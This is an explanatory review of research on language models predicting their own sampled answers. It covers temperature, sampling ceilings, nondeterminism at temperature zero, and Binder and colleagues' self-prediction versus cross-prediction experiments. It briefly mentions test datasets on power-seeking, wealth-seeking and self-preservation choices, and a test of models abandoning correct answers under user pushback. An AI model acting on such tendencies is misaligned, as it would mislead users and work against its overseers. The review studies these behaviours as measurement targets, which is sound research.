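# Language models predicting their own sampled choices in advance

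## What it means for a model to predict its own answer

In a self-prediction test, a researcher asks a large language model to predict something about its answer to a question, such as which option it will pick, what the second letter will be, or whether it will refuse. The researcher then puts the original question to the same model in a separate conversation and checks the prediction against the answer. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) explain in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that a model that could reliably predict its own behaviour would fill some of the gap. But a model's answers come partly from a random draw, so a prediction can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's self-knowledge.

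### How an answer comes about

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After the phrase "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

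The network only computes a probability for each possible next token, and software outside the network then picks one. In greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token every time. In sampling, it draws one at random, with each token's chance of selection equal to its probability. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

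A setting called temperature, written T, changes the odds before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the new values again add up to 1:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

Here p(i) is the probability the network computed for token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) explain in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding is the limit as T approaches zero. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 gives each of the four words a probability close to 0.25.

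*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, when asked for an animal, answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is therefore "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Suppose those are the odds at temperature 1 and each animal is a single token. At temperature 0.5, the odds become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and the second letter is "a" about 80% of the time. At temperature 0, the answer is always "cat" and the second letter is always "a". The network is the same in all three cases, but how predictable its answer is depends on the temperature, which the user or the company running the model chooses and the prompt does not normally mention.

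The temperature formula works on one token at a time. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) shows that sharpening each token is in general different from sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. For example, a model might begin its answer with "sea" 40% of the time, continuing with "lion" or "horse" equally often, and answer "cat" 35% of the time, with the rest spread over many other animals. At temperature zero, the software picks "sea" and then one of the two continuations, so it produces an answer with a total probability of 20% even though "cat" has a probability of 35%. Researchers usually use "most probable answer" to mean the model's output at temperature zero, which is exact for one-token answers and an approximation for longer ones.

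### One test from start to finish

In one task, Binder and colleagues give the model the prompt "What's the next animal? sheep, lion, cow" in a conversation that contains nothing else. The model's output is the object-level answer, which they generate at temperature zero in their main experiments. They then record a feature of that answer, called a behaviour property. For example, if the property is the second letter and the answer is "cat", they record "a".

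The model receives the hypothetical question in a separate conversation that contains nothing from the first. The question opens with words such as "Suppose you were asked the following", quotes the animal prompt in full, and ends with an instruction to give the second character of the model's output and nothing else. (Some versions open with "Previously, you were asked the following question", although the conversation contains no earlier question.) If the model outputs "a", the self-prediction is correct. The model's accuracy is the share of correct predictions over a large set of prompts.

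The model has to make its prediction and give its object-level answer in separate conversations. If both came in the same conversation, a model that had just predicted "e" could make its prediction correct by answering "bear".

When asked to predict its answer, a model may reply that it cannot know what it would have said, or give a whole word when asked for a letter. How researchers score these responses affects the results. Binder and colleagues drop a prompt if the object-level answer is unusable, since no prediction could then be right. If the prediction is unusable, they count it as wrong, so a model cannot raise its score by declining the hard cases. They report that models without special training refused about half of the hypothetical questions. Because refusals count as wrong, such a model cannot score much above 50% even if every prediction it makes is correct, so its low raw score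 partly reflects refusals.

### Why a property, and why no written reasoning

A model asked what its whole answer would be can get this right by ignoring the words "Suppose you were asked" and answering the quoted prompt as if it had arrived on its own. A high score would then show little more than that the model gives similar answers to similar prompts. Asking for the second letter of the answer instead prevents this, because the model has to arrive at something like "cat", refrain from outputting it, and output "a". Binder and colleagues describe this as "an extra computation" on their conference poster.

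Asking a model to predict a property of its answer can keep it from just answering the question, but how well this works depends on the property. *Looking Inward* uses properties such as the first, second or third character, the first, second or third word, whether the answer starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether a multiple-choice answer falls within a named pair of options, and whether a decision is the more wealth-seeking one. If the answer is only one word, its first word is the whole answer, so the model can again just answer the question. A model can also predict a property correctly while being wrong about the answer. If it expected to say "bat" but then said "cat", it would still get credit for predicting "a" as the second character.

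Most of these tests also forbid chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. A model allowed to reason this way could write "cat", look back at the word and report its second letter, which only requires being able to answer the question and spell. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, rule out chain of thought for this reason. In one of their tasks, a model must predict the word at a given position in its coming output, from the first to the tenth, and is told to answer immediately without any thinking. Binder and colleagues also forbid chain of thought, but because they hypothesised that a basic ability to predict oneself would not depend on written reasoning. They left studying the two together to later work.

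The ban on written reasoning makes the task much harder, because the model has to find its likely answer and extract the property inside the network, before it outputs its first token. A model that scores poorly under the ban might still do well if it could write out its reasoning. Written reasoning would not remove chance, though, because any trial answer the model writes is a separate draw from the one the researcher will check.

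### What a score has to beat

Whether 75% accuracy is good depends on how varied the answers were. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time without reading the prompts, so 75% is worse than that guess. The most-common-answer baseline is the accuracy of always guessing a property's most frequent value. Binder and colleagues treat any self-prediction that does not beat this baseline as a failure.

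Beating this baseline shows that a model's predictions respond to the prompt, but not that they draw on anything specific to that model. Many language models would continue a list of animals in much the same way, so a model could predict the second letter of its own continuation from a general sense of what language models tend to write. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic. A model that correctly reports that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 has reported a property of what it would output, but any competent model could say the same.

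The remedy is cross-prediction, in which one model predicts a property of another model's answer. If GPT-4o can predict the second letter of Llama's answers as well as Llama can, Llama's success needs no special explanation. If Llama does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside predictor with the same evidence lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) defines the criterion as a predictive advantage over an equally informed external model. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in models they had trained for the task, though researchers dispute how to interpret it.

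Researchers differ on what makes a second model as well informed as the first. Binder and colleagues train the second model on thousands of the first model's answers, which is a demanding standard. Naphade and colleagues ask other models to predict the first one without such training. Blandfort and Pawar add a control that needs no second model. They ask the same model the same question about "capable AI agents in general" and check whether asking it about itself has any benefit.

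Several of these papers call the ability introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that a model can be better at modelling itself than at modelling others without any explicit awareness of its own processing. "Self-prediction" is the safer term because it doesn't imply how the model makes the prediction.

### What exactly the model has to predict

Whether "a" is the right prediction in the animal example depends on what the researcher compares it with. One option is a single draw, where the researcher runs the prompt once at temperature 1 and records the animal. This is closest to what a chatbot user experiences, but "a" will be wrong three times in ten even though it is the best available guess.

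Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness from sampling and makes the most probable answer the target. If that answer is "cat", the second letter is "a", and chance can't explain why a model predicted "e". But the most probable answer doesn't always contain the most probable letter. If the odds were "bear" 40%, "cat" 35% and "bat" 25%, the correct prediction would be "e", from "bear", even though "a" is the more probable second letter, at 60%. A model with perfect information about its own odds would be marked wrong if it predicted the more probable letter.

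Temperature zero is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. In an article that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes this mainly to servers grouping requests into batches whose size varies with load, which slightly changes the numerical results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change the answer.

The most informative target is the whole distribution. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 prompts, drew 20 answers and 20 predictions for each at temperature 1, and compared the proportions. In the animal example, a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% of the time. Blandfort and Pawar reduce the distribution to a single rate, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user pushes back, and ask the model to estimate that rate. A single less likely answer, such as "bear", has little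 effect on the accuracy of this kind of prediction. The measurement still varies by chance, since 20 draws from a model whose true rate is 70% will commonly give anything from 60% to 80%.

The choice of target matters because a plain error count mixes unlucky samples with mistakes about the model's own tendencies. Suppose two models must each predict the second letter of their answer, and at temperature 1 both have the same odds, with "cat" more likely than "bear". The first model predicts "a" and then outputs "bear". The second predicts "e" and then outputs "cat". Both predictions count as errors, although the first was the best possible and the second was wrong about which answer was more likely. If the second model had happened to output "bear", its prediction would have counted as a success.

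A computer's random draw can be fixed in advance by information the model cannot access. SGLang, a program for running language models, lets a user attach a fixed number called a seed to a request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the output is then repeatable even above temperature zero, so the answer is fixed before anyone asks for the prediction. But the seed belongs to the sampling software and appears neither in the prompt nor in the network. Without it, a prediction can be no more accurate than the answer probabilities allow. A failed prediction could therefore mean either that the model lacked knowledge of itself or that nothing available to it had yet settled the outcome.

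## How much error sampling alone produces

The probabilities of a model's answers set an exact limit on how often anyone can correctly predict its answers. A researcher who knows this limit can distinguish errors caused by random sampling from those with other causes.

### The sampling ceiling

For a given prompt, let q(v) be the probability that the model's answer has the value v of some behaviour property, for example that its second letter is "a". A predictor names the value v with probability r(v). The prediction and the answer come from separate conversations, so the two draws are independent, and the probability that they match is

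$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_v r(v)\,q(v)$$

This is an average of the answer probabilities q(v), weighted by the predictor's probabilities r(v). It can't exceed the largest q(v), so no predictor can be right more often than that. A predictor that always names the most probable value reaches this limit, which is the sampling ceiling. In the animal example from Binder and colleagues, the second letter is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, so the ceiling is 70%. The ceiling is the same for the model itself, another model, and a researcher who has read every number in the network, because none of them knows how the draw will turn out.

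A model can know its odds exactly and still score below the ceiling if the software samples the prediction too. Suppose that the model, when asked for its prediction, gives "a" a probability of 70% and "e" a probability of 30%, matching the true odds. Then r(v) equals q(v), and

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_v q(v)^2 = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

The model scores 58% instead of 70% because it sometimes predicts "e". The researcher can remove this loss by taking the prediction at temperature zero, where the model always predicts "a". If the prediction were taken at a temperature of 0.5, the model would predict "a" 84% of the time and score 64%.

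The ceiling depends on the temperature at which the answer is sampled. If each animal is one token, the ceiling in the animal example rises from 70% at temperature 1 to about 80% at 0.5 and 100% at zero, although the model's knowledge of itself hasn't changed.

Lowering the temperature doesn't always raise the ceiling, though. Suppose that at temperature 1 the odds are 40% for "bear", 35% for "cat" and 25% for "bat", so the second letter is "a" 60% of the time. At 0.5, "bear" rises to 46% and "a" falls to 54%. At 0.25, "bear" reaches 58%, which makes "e" the better guess. As the temperature falls toward 0, the ceiling drops from 60% to 50% and then climbs to 100%.

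### Dividing up the errors

Suppose a test has three kinds of prompt in equal numbers. The first kind always gets the same answer, so its ceiling is 100%. The second has the 70% ceiling of the animal example. The third is an even choice between two letters, so its ceiling is 50%. The best score any predictor can expect on the whole test is the average of the three ceilings, 73.3%.

Suppose a model scores 55%, 45 points short of perfect. Sampling accounts for 26.7 of those points (100 minus 73.3), and no amount of self-knowledge would recover them. The model may have lost the other 18.3 (73.3 minus 55) by misjudging which answer was most likely, extracting the wrong letter from the right animal, or refusing to predict.

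If the software also sampled the predictions, that second draw could account for part of the 18.3 points. A model whose predictions had exactly the same odds as its choices would score 100%, 58% and 50% on the three kinds of prompt, or 69.3% on average, which leaves 14.3 points for other causes. These are all expected values, and scores in a real test vary by chance. With 100 prompts of each kind, even a predictor that always names the most probable letter will typically score about two points above or below 73.3%.

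The total also doesn't show where the errors are. A model would score 55% if it did as well as possible on the two uncertain kinds of prompt and got only 45% of the settled ones right. It would also score 55% if it got every settled prompt right, always named "e" on the animal prompt, and on 30% of the even choices named a letter that never occurs. Reporting scores separately for prompts with high and low ceilings helps distinguish these failures. On a settled prompt, chance explains none of the errors. But many settled prompts are like 9 × 4, where most models give the same answer, so success on them is weak evidence of privileged access.

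The ceiling also changes how a score compares with the most-common-answer baseline. Suppose the answers to the settled prompts all have "o" as their second letter, while answers to the other two kinds of prompt have "a" or "e", and "a" is more likely on the animal prompt. Always guessing "a" then scores 0%, 70% and 50%, or 40% on average. A score of 55% is 15 points above this baseline, which is a quarter of the way from the baseline to 100%, but 45% of the way to the best achievable score.

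Sampling lowers the scores of self-prediction and cross-prediction alike, so it can't create a lasting advantage for one over the other. It can hide an advantage, though. For a property with two values, let q be the probability of the likelier value and k the share of prompts on which a predictor correctly names that value. The expected score is

$$kq + (1-k)(1-q) = (1-q) + k(2q-1)$$

With q at 70%, the factor 2q − 1 is 0.4. A model that names its own likelier letter on 90% of prompts scores 66%, and an outside model that names that letter on 70% of prompts scores 58%. The 20-point difference in knowledge becomes an 8-point difference in scores, so a researcher needs many more prompts to detect it.

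### Estimating the ceiling from repeated answers

For an open-weight model, whose network anyone can download, a researcher can read the probabilities of one-token answers and calculate the ceiling from them. Otherwise, researchers usually estimate it by running the original prompt many times and taking the share of answers that have the most common value. If 14 of 20 answers have "a" as their second letter, the estimate is 70%.

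This method overstates the ceiling because the researcher picks the most common answer after seeing the results. Suppose a model is as likely to give "a" as "e". In 20 answers, one letter will usually be ahead by chance, with a split such as 11 to 9 or 13 to 7. The majority share is never below 50% and averages about 59%. The table gives the average estimate for two true ceilings when the property has only two values.

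| Answers per prompt | Estimate when the true ceiling is 50% | Estimate when the true ceiling is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 79% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% |
| 20 | 59% | 70% |
| 100 | 54% | 70% |

The overstatement is largest when the model is almost equally likely to give either answer. If it gives one answer 70% of the time, twenty samples nearly always show which answer is more common, so the estimate is almost exact, but at 50% even a hundred samples give an estimate four points too high. A researcher who runs each prompt once and counts every mismatch as the model's mistake is in effect assuming a ceiling of 100% for every prompt.

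An overstated ceiling makes the model's self-knowledge look worse than it is. In the three-prompt example, five answers per prompt would put the average ceiling at about 81%. The researcher would then attribute 26 points of error to something other than sampling, when the true figure is 18.3. With twenty answers per prompt, the researcher would attribute about 21 points to something other than sampling.

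One way to check is to count how often two of the repeated answers agree. If 14 answers have "a" and 6 have "e", 106 of the 190 possible pairs agree, or 56%. On average, this share equals the sum of the squared probabilities however few answers there are, and that sum is never above the ceiling. So on average the true ceiling lies between the share of agreeing pairs and the majority share. (Tests that compare predicted with measured behaviour rates need a similar correction, made to a correlation.)

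### When the wording varies but the property does not

A task that looks random can still have a very high ceiling on prediction accuracy. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked several language models to flip a coin. Llama 3 answered "heads" in all 660 flips at temperatures from 0 to 1, so predicting heads would have been right every time. A model that relied on its knowledge of real coins would instead predict even chances. With the prompt "flip a fair coin" at temperature 1, GPT-4 gave heads in 89% of responses, so the ceiling for predicting whether it would give heads was about 89%.

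Conversely, the answer can vary a lot while the property doesn't vary at all. Suppose a model asked for an animal is equally likely to answer "cow", "dog", "fox", "goat" or "horse". A prediction of the whole answer can be right only 20% of the time, but the second letter is always "o". The probability of a property value is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that share it, so a property's ceiling is never lower than the ceiling for the exact answer and is often much higher.

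*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave three Claude 4.5 models the same programming prompts 50 times each at temperature zero and got between 3 and 21 distinct files, depending on the model and the prompt. The files differed in variable names, spacing and the phrasing of comments, but not in whether they contained the class of tests the experiment was about. The ceiling on accuracy would have been 100% for a model predicting whether it would write those tests, and lower for one predicting the exact length of the file. The number of distinct outputs is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling unless the model has to predict the exact text.

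### What still varies at temperature zero

The formula gives a ceiling of 100% at temperature zero, because the software always takes the most probable token. Those Claude models still varied at temperature zero, and such variation matters for Binder and colleagues' results because they score their main experiments at that setting. Binder has said that OpenAI's hosted models were not deterministic at temperature zero in practice, and that this limited how high self-prediction could score even though the team tried to account for it by sampling repeatedly. He thought the cause was probably the way servers batch requests to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks.

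Later work points to a more general cause, the changing batch sizes mentioned earlier. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for each token, and their order depends partly on how many requests the software is processing together.

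This variation comes from how requests are batched, not from a random-number generator or processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) similarly explains that the calculation can be fully repeatable for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request is placed in. The result looks random to the user, who doesn't control the other requests. Neither the model nor an outside predictor has access to the size of the future batch, so this limits predictions in the same way as the random draw does.

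*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran a single prompt through Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in five different batches, always taking the most probable token. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the output diverged at the 58th token from the output of the prompt run alone, but in batches of 32 and 128 it matched. Qwen3-8B is not a mixture-of-experts model, so the variation Binder described does not require that design.

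Measurements of how often outputs vary give a wide range of figures:

- *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and llama3.1-8b less than a tenth of the time.
- Thinking Machines Lab got 80 distinct outputs from 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, according to the blog post *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens.
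- *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) counted the different sequences of actions that AI agents took in five runs of the same question. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 distinct sequences and GPT-5 averaged 1.4, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took the same actions every time.
- *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied the type and number of graphics processors as well as the batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9% when the computer stored numbers in a common 16-bit format, and hardly at all with 32 bits.

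These figures aren't comparable, since they count different things over outputs of different lengths. Of these differences, length matters most for self-prediction. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small Qwen model's answers to 256 mathematics questions when it processed each one alone and in a batch of 32. The chosen token changed at 197 of about 30,000 steps, or 0.66%. At that rate, an answer of 119 tokens, the average length in the test, has about a 54% chance of containing at least one change, and 53.8% of the answers did contain one. A one-token answer would have changed less than 1% of the time.

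Most of Binder and colleagues' tasks ask for a word, a number or an option letter, so variation of this size would lower the highest possible accuracy by only a few points. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a small model solving mathematics problems, and a prompt such as "What's the next animal?" allows more answers. A few points would explain very little of the error of a model that predicts itself wrongly half the time, though they matter for a model that is almost always right.

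A researcher who runs an open-weight model can remove most of the variation. With 32-bit numbers, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changes in 32,640 steps, but this took roughly twice the memory and computation. A short check can be misleading. For one model in a 16-bit format, they found no numerical differences in texts of 512 tokens, but in texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the steps differed at two of the three batch sizes they tried.

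Researchers can no longer set the temperature to zero on many commercial models. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5-series reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that, among newer models, two GPT-6 models and two Claude 5.5 models rejected a temperature of zero, while the Gemini models accepted it but ignored it. Even where the setting exists, it may not work as expected. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the Gemini 3 Pro service gave identical sequences of actions in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, until the researchers changed a second sampling setting.

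When such models predict their own answers, the answer they must predict is always sampled, often after sampled reasoning. Researchers can neither remove the randomness nor read the probability of every answer, so they can find the ceiling on prediction accuracy only by running each prompt repeatedly.

### Near ties

Tiny numerical differences can change the chosen token only if the top two candidates have almost the same score. In one experiment, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small Qwen model on 32,640 steps, first one text at a time and then in batches of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 steps, all of them among the 1,405 where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run, nothing changed.

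The softmax function turns a gap of g between two scores into a ratio of eᵍ between their probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens, a gap of 0.05 gives them probabilities of 51.2% and 48.8%. At lower numerical precision, changes can occur at somewhat larger gaps. In the mathematics test, which used a coarser 16-bit format, the median gap at a change was 0.125, or about 53% against 47%, and the largest was 0.5, or 62% against 38%.

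The same mathematics explains why a confident answer is stable. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models 50 times on each of a set of questions, in batches with other prompts, and recorded the probabilities of the leading tokens. The tokens' scores varied by similar amounts at every level of probability, but the probabilities varied noticeably only between about 10% and 90%. With two tokens, a small change in the gap between their scores moves a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that change. A change of 0.05 therefore moves a probability of 50% by about 1.3 percentage points and a probability of 99% by about 0.05 points.

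Fu and colleagues found that these variations grew with batch size. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical numerical error stayed within 3% as they increased the batch from 2 to 64, so it isn't clear that a busier server is generally less predictable. Both papers imply that prompts are most affected when no option is much more probable than the others.

Near ties make self-prediction hard even when the computation is perfectly repeatable. If "cat" has a probability of 51% and "bear" has 49%, "cat" is the only correct answer at temperature zero, so the ceiling on accuracy rises from 51% at temperature 1 to 100%. But a model would need to know its own probabilities to within about a point to tell which word is more likely. A model that knew them to within five points would know a great deal about itself and still do little better than chance on prompts like this. At temperature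 1, the researcher would see from the 51% ceiling that there was almost nothing to predict. Sampling repeated answers at temperature 1 can therefore be useful even when the test uses temperature zero, because it shows which prompts are near ties.

A small change in the prompt can also switch which of two close candidates is more likely. Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked models for a series of 20 coin flips at temperature 1.5 and varied whether the instructions mentioned heads or tails first. Qwen 2, a small open-weight model, began 47% of its sequences with heads when heads was mentioned first and 91% when tails was. The best prediction of its first flip therefore changes from tails, which would be right 53% of the time, to heads, which would be right 91% of the time. With the same change, Llama 3 rose from 50% heads to 80%, but GPT-3.5 fell from 76% to 50%, so a general rule about word order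 would not have predicted all of these changes.

This matters because a hypothetical question always adds words before and after the original prompt. If a model predicts itself by internally working out its answer, the extra words may change that answer from "cat" to "bear". The model would then report the second letter of "bear" correctly but be wrong about its answer to the original prompt. This error would occur even at temperature zero on a perfectly repeatable computer, so it doesn't come from the random draw and belongs under "something else" in the accounting above. Whether it counts as poor self-knowledge depends on how much the wording matters, which a researcher can test by putting a neutral sentence before the original prompt. If that alone changes the answer, a failed prediction on that prompt is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge.

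## Training a model to predict itself, and comparing it with another model

The method of comparing self-prediction with cross-prediction comes from Binder and colleagues, who released their paper in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but later researchers have reused the design or disputed it. The trained models predicted themselves wrongly at least half the time, even though the answers were taken at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from sampling.

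### How the training works

To create each training example, the researchers give the model a prompt such as "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and record its output, for example "Togo". They then extract a property of the output, such as its second character, "o". The training example pairs a hypothetical question, which quotes the country prompt and asks for the second character of the response, with the correct reply, "o". Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, uses this pair, which doesn't include the word "Togo", to make "o" a more probable reply to the question.

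Binder and colleagues call this self-prediction training. They trained each model on about 30,000 examples, using each example only once to avoid memorisation. The examples came from six datasets, and they kept another six for testing.

| Used for training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence from Wikipedia | Completing a sentence from a story |
| Naming the next country in a list | Naming the next animal in a list |
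| Naming the next colour in a list | Naming the next English word in a list |
| Choices between wealth and other values | Choices between short-term and long-term gain |
| Choices about gaining power | Choices between self-preservation and helping others |
| ARC, multiple-choice science questions | MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects |

None of the test datasets appear in training, so a model can't pass the test by remembering its answers to the training prompts. But every test dataset closely resembles a training dataset, and the properties to be predicted are the same in both. For example, a model trained to give the second character of the next country it would name is tested on the second character of the next animal it would name. The test therefore shows whether the skill carries over to new prompts, but gives little evidence about whether it carries over to new kinds of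 question.

### How much the models improved

Training raised average accuracy on the test datasets from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Results differed widely between properties. The table gives accuracy before and after training for the seven properties that Binder and colleagues report separately for these three models.

| Property | GPT-4o | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 |
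|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5% → 63.2% | 28.4% → 67.3% | 3.5% → 45.6% |
| Third word | 7.4% → 8.8% | 1.6% → 6.2% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Second character | 19.0% → 49.8% | 19.1% → 47.6% | 16.0% → 32.3% |
| Even or odd number | 40.4% → 60.7% | 57.7% → 63.2% | 60.4% → 45.9% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% → 74.4% | 51.2% → 64.0% | 42.0% → 73.9% |
| Fits a described attitude, such as wealth-seeking | 78.0% → 86.8% | 60.4% → 72.7% | 38.7% → 62.1% |
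| Option falls within a named set | 77.5% → 92.3% | 84.6% → 89.3% | 71.1% → 86.6% |

The scores in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the last four properties have only two possible values, while a first word could be almost anything. Binder and colleagues therefore calculate the most-common-answer baseline separately for each model, task and property. Before training, the models' average scores were close to this baseline or below it. After training, GPT-4o scored above the baseline on some properties, but not on the third word of its answer.

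After training, GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting whether its number would be even. It scored 45.9%, below what it would have scored by always giving the more common reply. The averages also leave out several properties of longer answers, such as the name of a story's main character, because most models could not beat the baseline on them. An average near 50% therefore covers only properties that the researchers already expected models to be able to predict.

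### The comparison with a second model

Improvement after training doesn't show that a model has privileged access, because any capable model could learn a lot about Llama from thousands of its answers. Binder and colleagues therefore gave a different model the same kind of training on Llama's answers.

The researchers first trained Llama to predict itself. This slightly changed its ordinary answers, so they collected new answers from the trained Llama and used them to train GPT-4o, with the same number and mix of examples as Llama had been given. Both models then predicted the trained Llama's answers on the six test datasets. Any advantage from the training data would have gone to GPT-4o, because its examples came from the version of Llama being predicted, while Llama's came from answers it gave before its training.

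Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, a gap of about 17 points. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, a gap of about 13 points. The swap is important because a single comparison could simply reflect which model is better at this kind of task. If one model were better at it, that model should have been the better predictor of both.

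GPT-4 also had a clear advantage over the models trained to predict it. GPT-3.5's advantage was statistically significant but only 0.8 points. On new prompts from the six training datasets, GPT-3.5 had no advantage, while the other three models kept theirs. In the first version of the paper, Binder and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was too weak in general to work out an answer and a property of it in one go. If so, it might have had information about itself that it couldn't use.

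Binder and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o needed more examples to predict Llama by training it on different numbers of Llama's answers. Its accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 34.7% with 5,000, then levelled off, at 35.2% with 10,000 and 35.1% with 30,000. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4 predicting itself. The paper reports two figures for GPT-4o predicting Llama with the full training set, 31.8% in the main comparison and 35.1% here, without explaining the difference. Llama's advantage in predicting itself is 17 points using the first figure and 13 using the second.

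Binder has said that unpublished experiments showed a similarly flat curve for self-prediction past a certain number of examples. He thinks this may mean the training mostly brings out an ability the model already has. The flat curve for GPT-4o shows that more examples of the same kind would not have closed the gap. Another outsider might still close it, and Binder and colleagues accept that it may be possible to work out a fact from the data even if one model fails to predict it.

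The wording of the questions may also have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. They all said "you", so they asked GPT-4o about "your response" when the correct answer depended on what GPT-4 had said. When the researchers repeated the training of GPT-4o on GPT-4's answers with "another model" in place of "you", its accuracy rose only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 predicted itself correctly 48.6% of the time.

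Binder and colleagues also report that models trained to predict themselves were better calibrated than other models trained to predict them, and that when further training changed GPT-4o's answers, its predictions tended to change to match. Both findings fit their view that the models have privileged access to information about themselves. However, a model may also predict itself well only because it answers a question and a reworded version of it similarly.

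### Where the advantage disappears

Chatbots often change an answer when a user questions it. In the first version of the paper, Binder and colleagues tested whether Llama could predict when it would do this. In their example, the conversation contains a multiple-choice question and the model's answer. The user then asks whether the model would change its answer if told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model must reply yes or no.

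Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time after training on examples of it, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. But GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 76.5% of the time. The researchers also found no self-prediction advantage when models had to predict whether a user's stated opinion would sway them. The conference version leaves out the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o.

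Llama's 74.5% is far higher than its 48.5% average in the main experiment, but it predicted itself better than the other model did only in the main experiment. Its higher accuracy here may come from patterns that any well-informed observer could learn, since the conversation shows both the question and Llama's first answer. If Llama changes its answer more often when the question is hard or its first answer is wrong, GPT-4o could learn that pattern without access to Llama's network. Binder and colleagues don't test this explanation.

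In practice, a developer would more likely want to know whether a model will give way under pressure, and another model predicted this just as well as the model itself did. Nobody needs a model to predict the second letter of the next animal it will name, because running the prompt gives the answer directly.

### Does the training carry over to other tests?

If self-prediction training gave a model general knowledge of itself, it should also improve the model's scores on other tests of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested this with the Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of tasks that measure what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. On Predict Tokens, a task very close to self-prediction, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.41 after the training.

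The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on similar tasks but put worked examples in each prompt, so that it could learn the tasks without any information about itself. That copy stayed at 0.26, so practice with the format doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

The improvement did not extend to the dataset as a whole. GPT-4o's overall score was 0.47 before training, 0.48 after self-prediction training and 0.49 for the copy trained with worked examples. With an added prompt about the model's situation, both trained versions scored 0.53.

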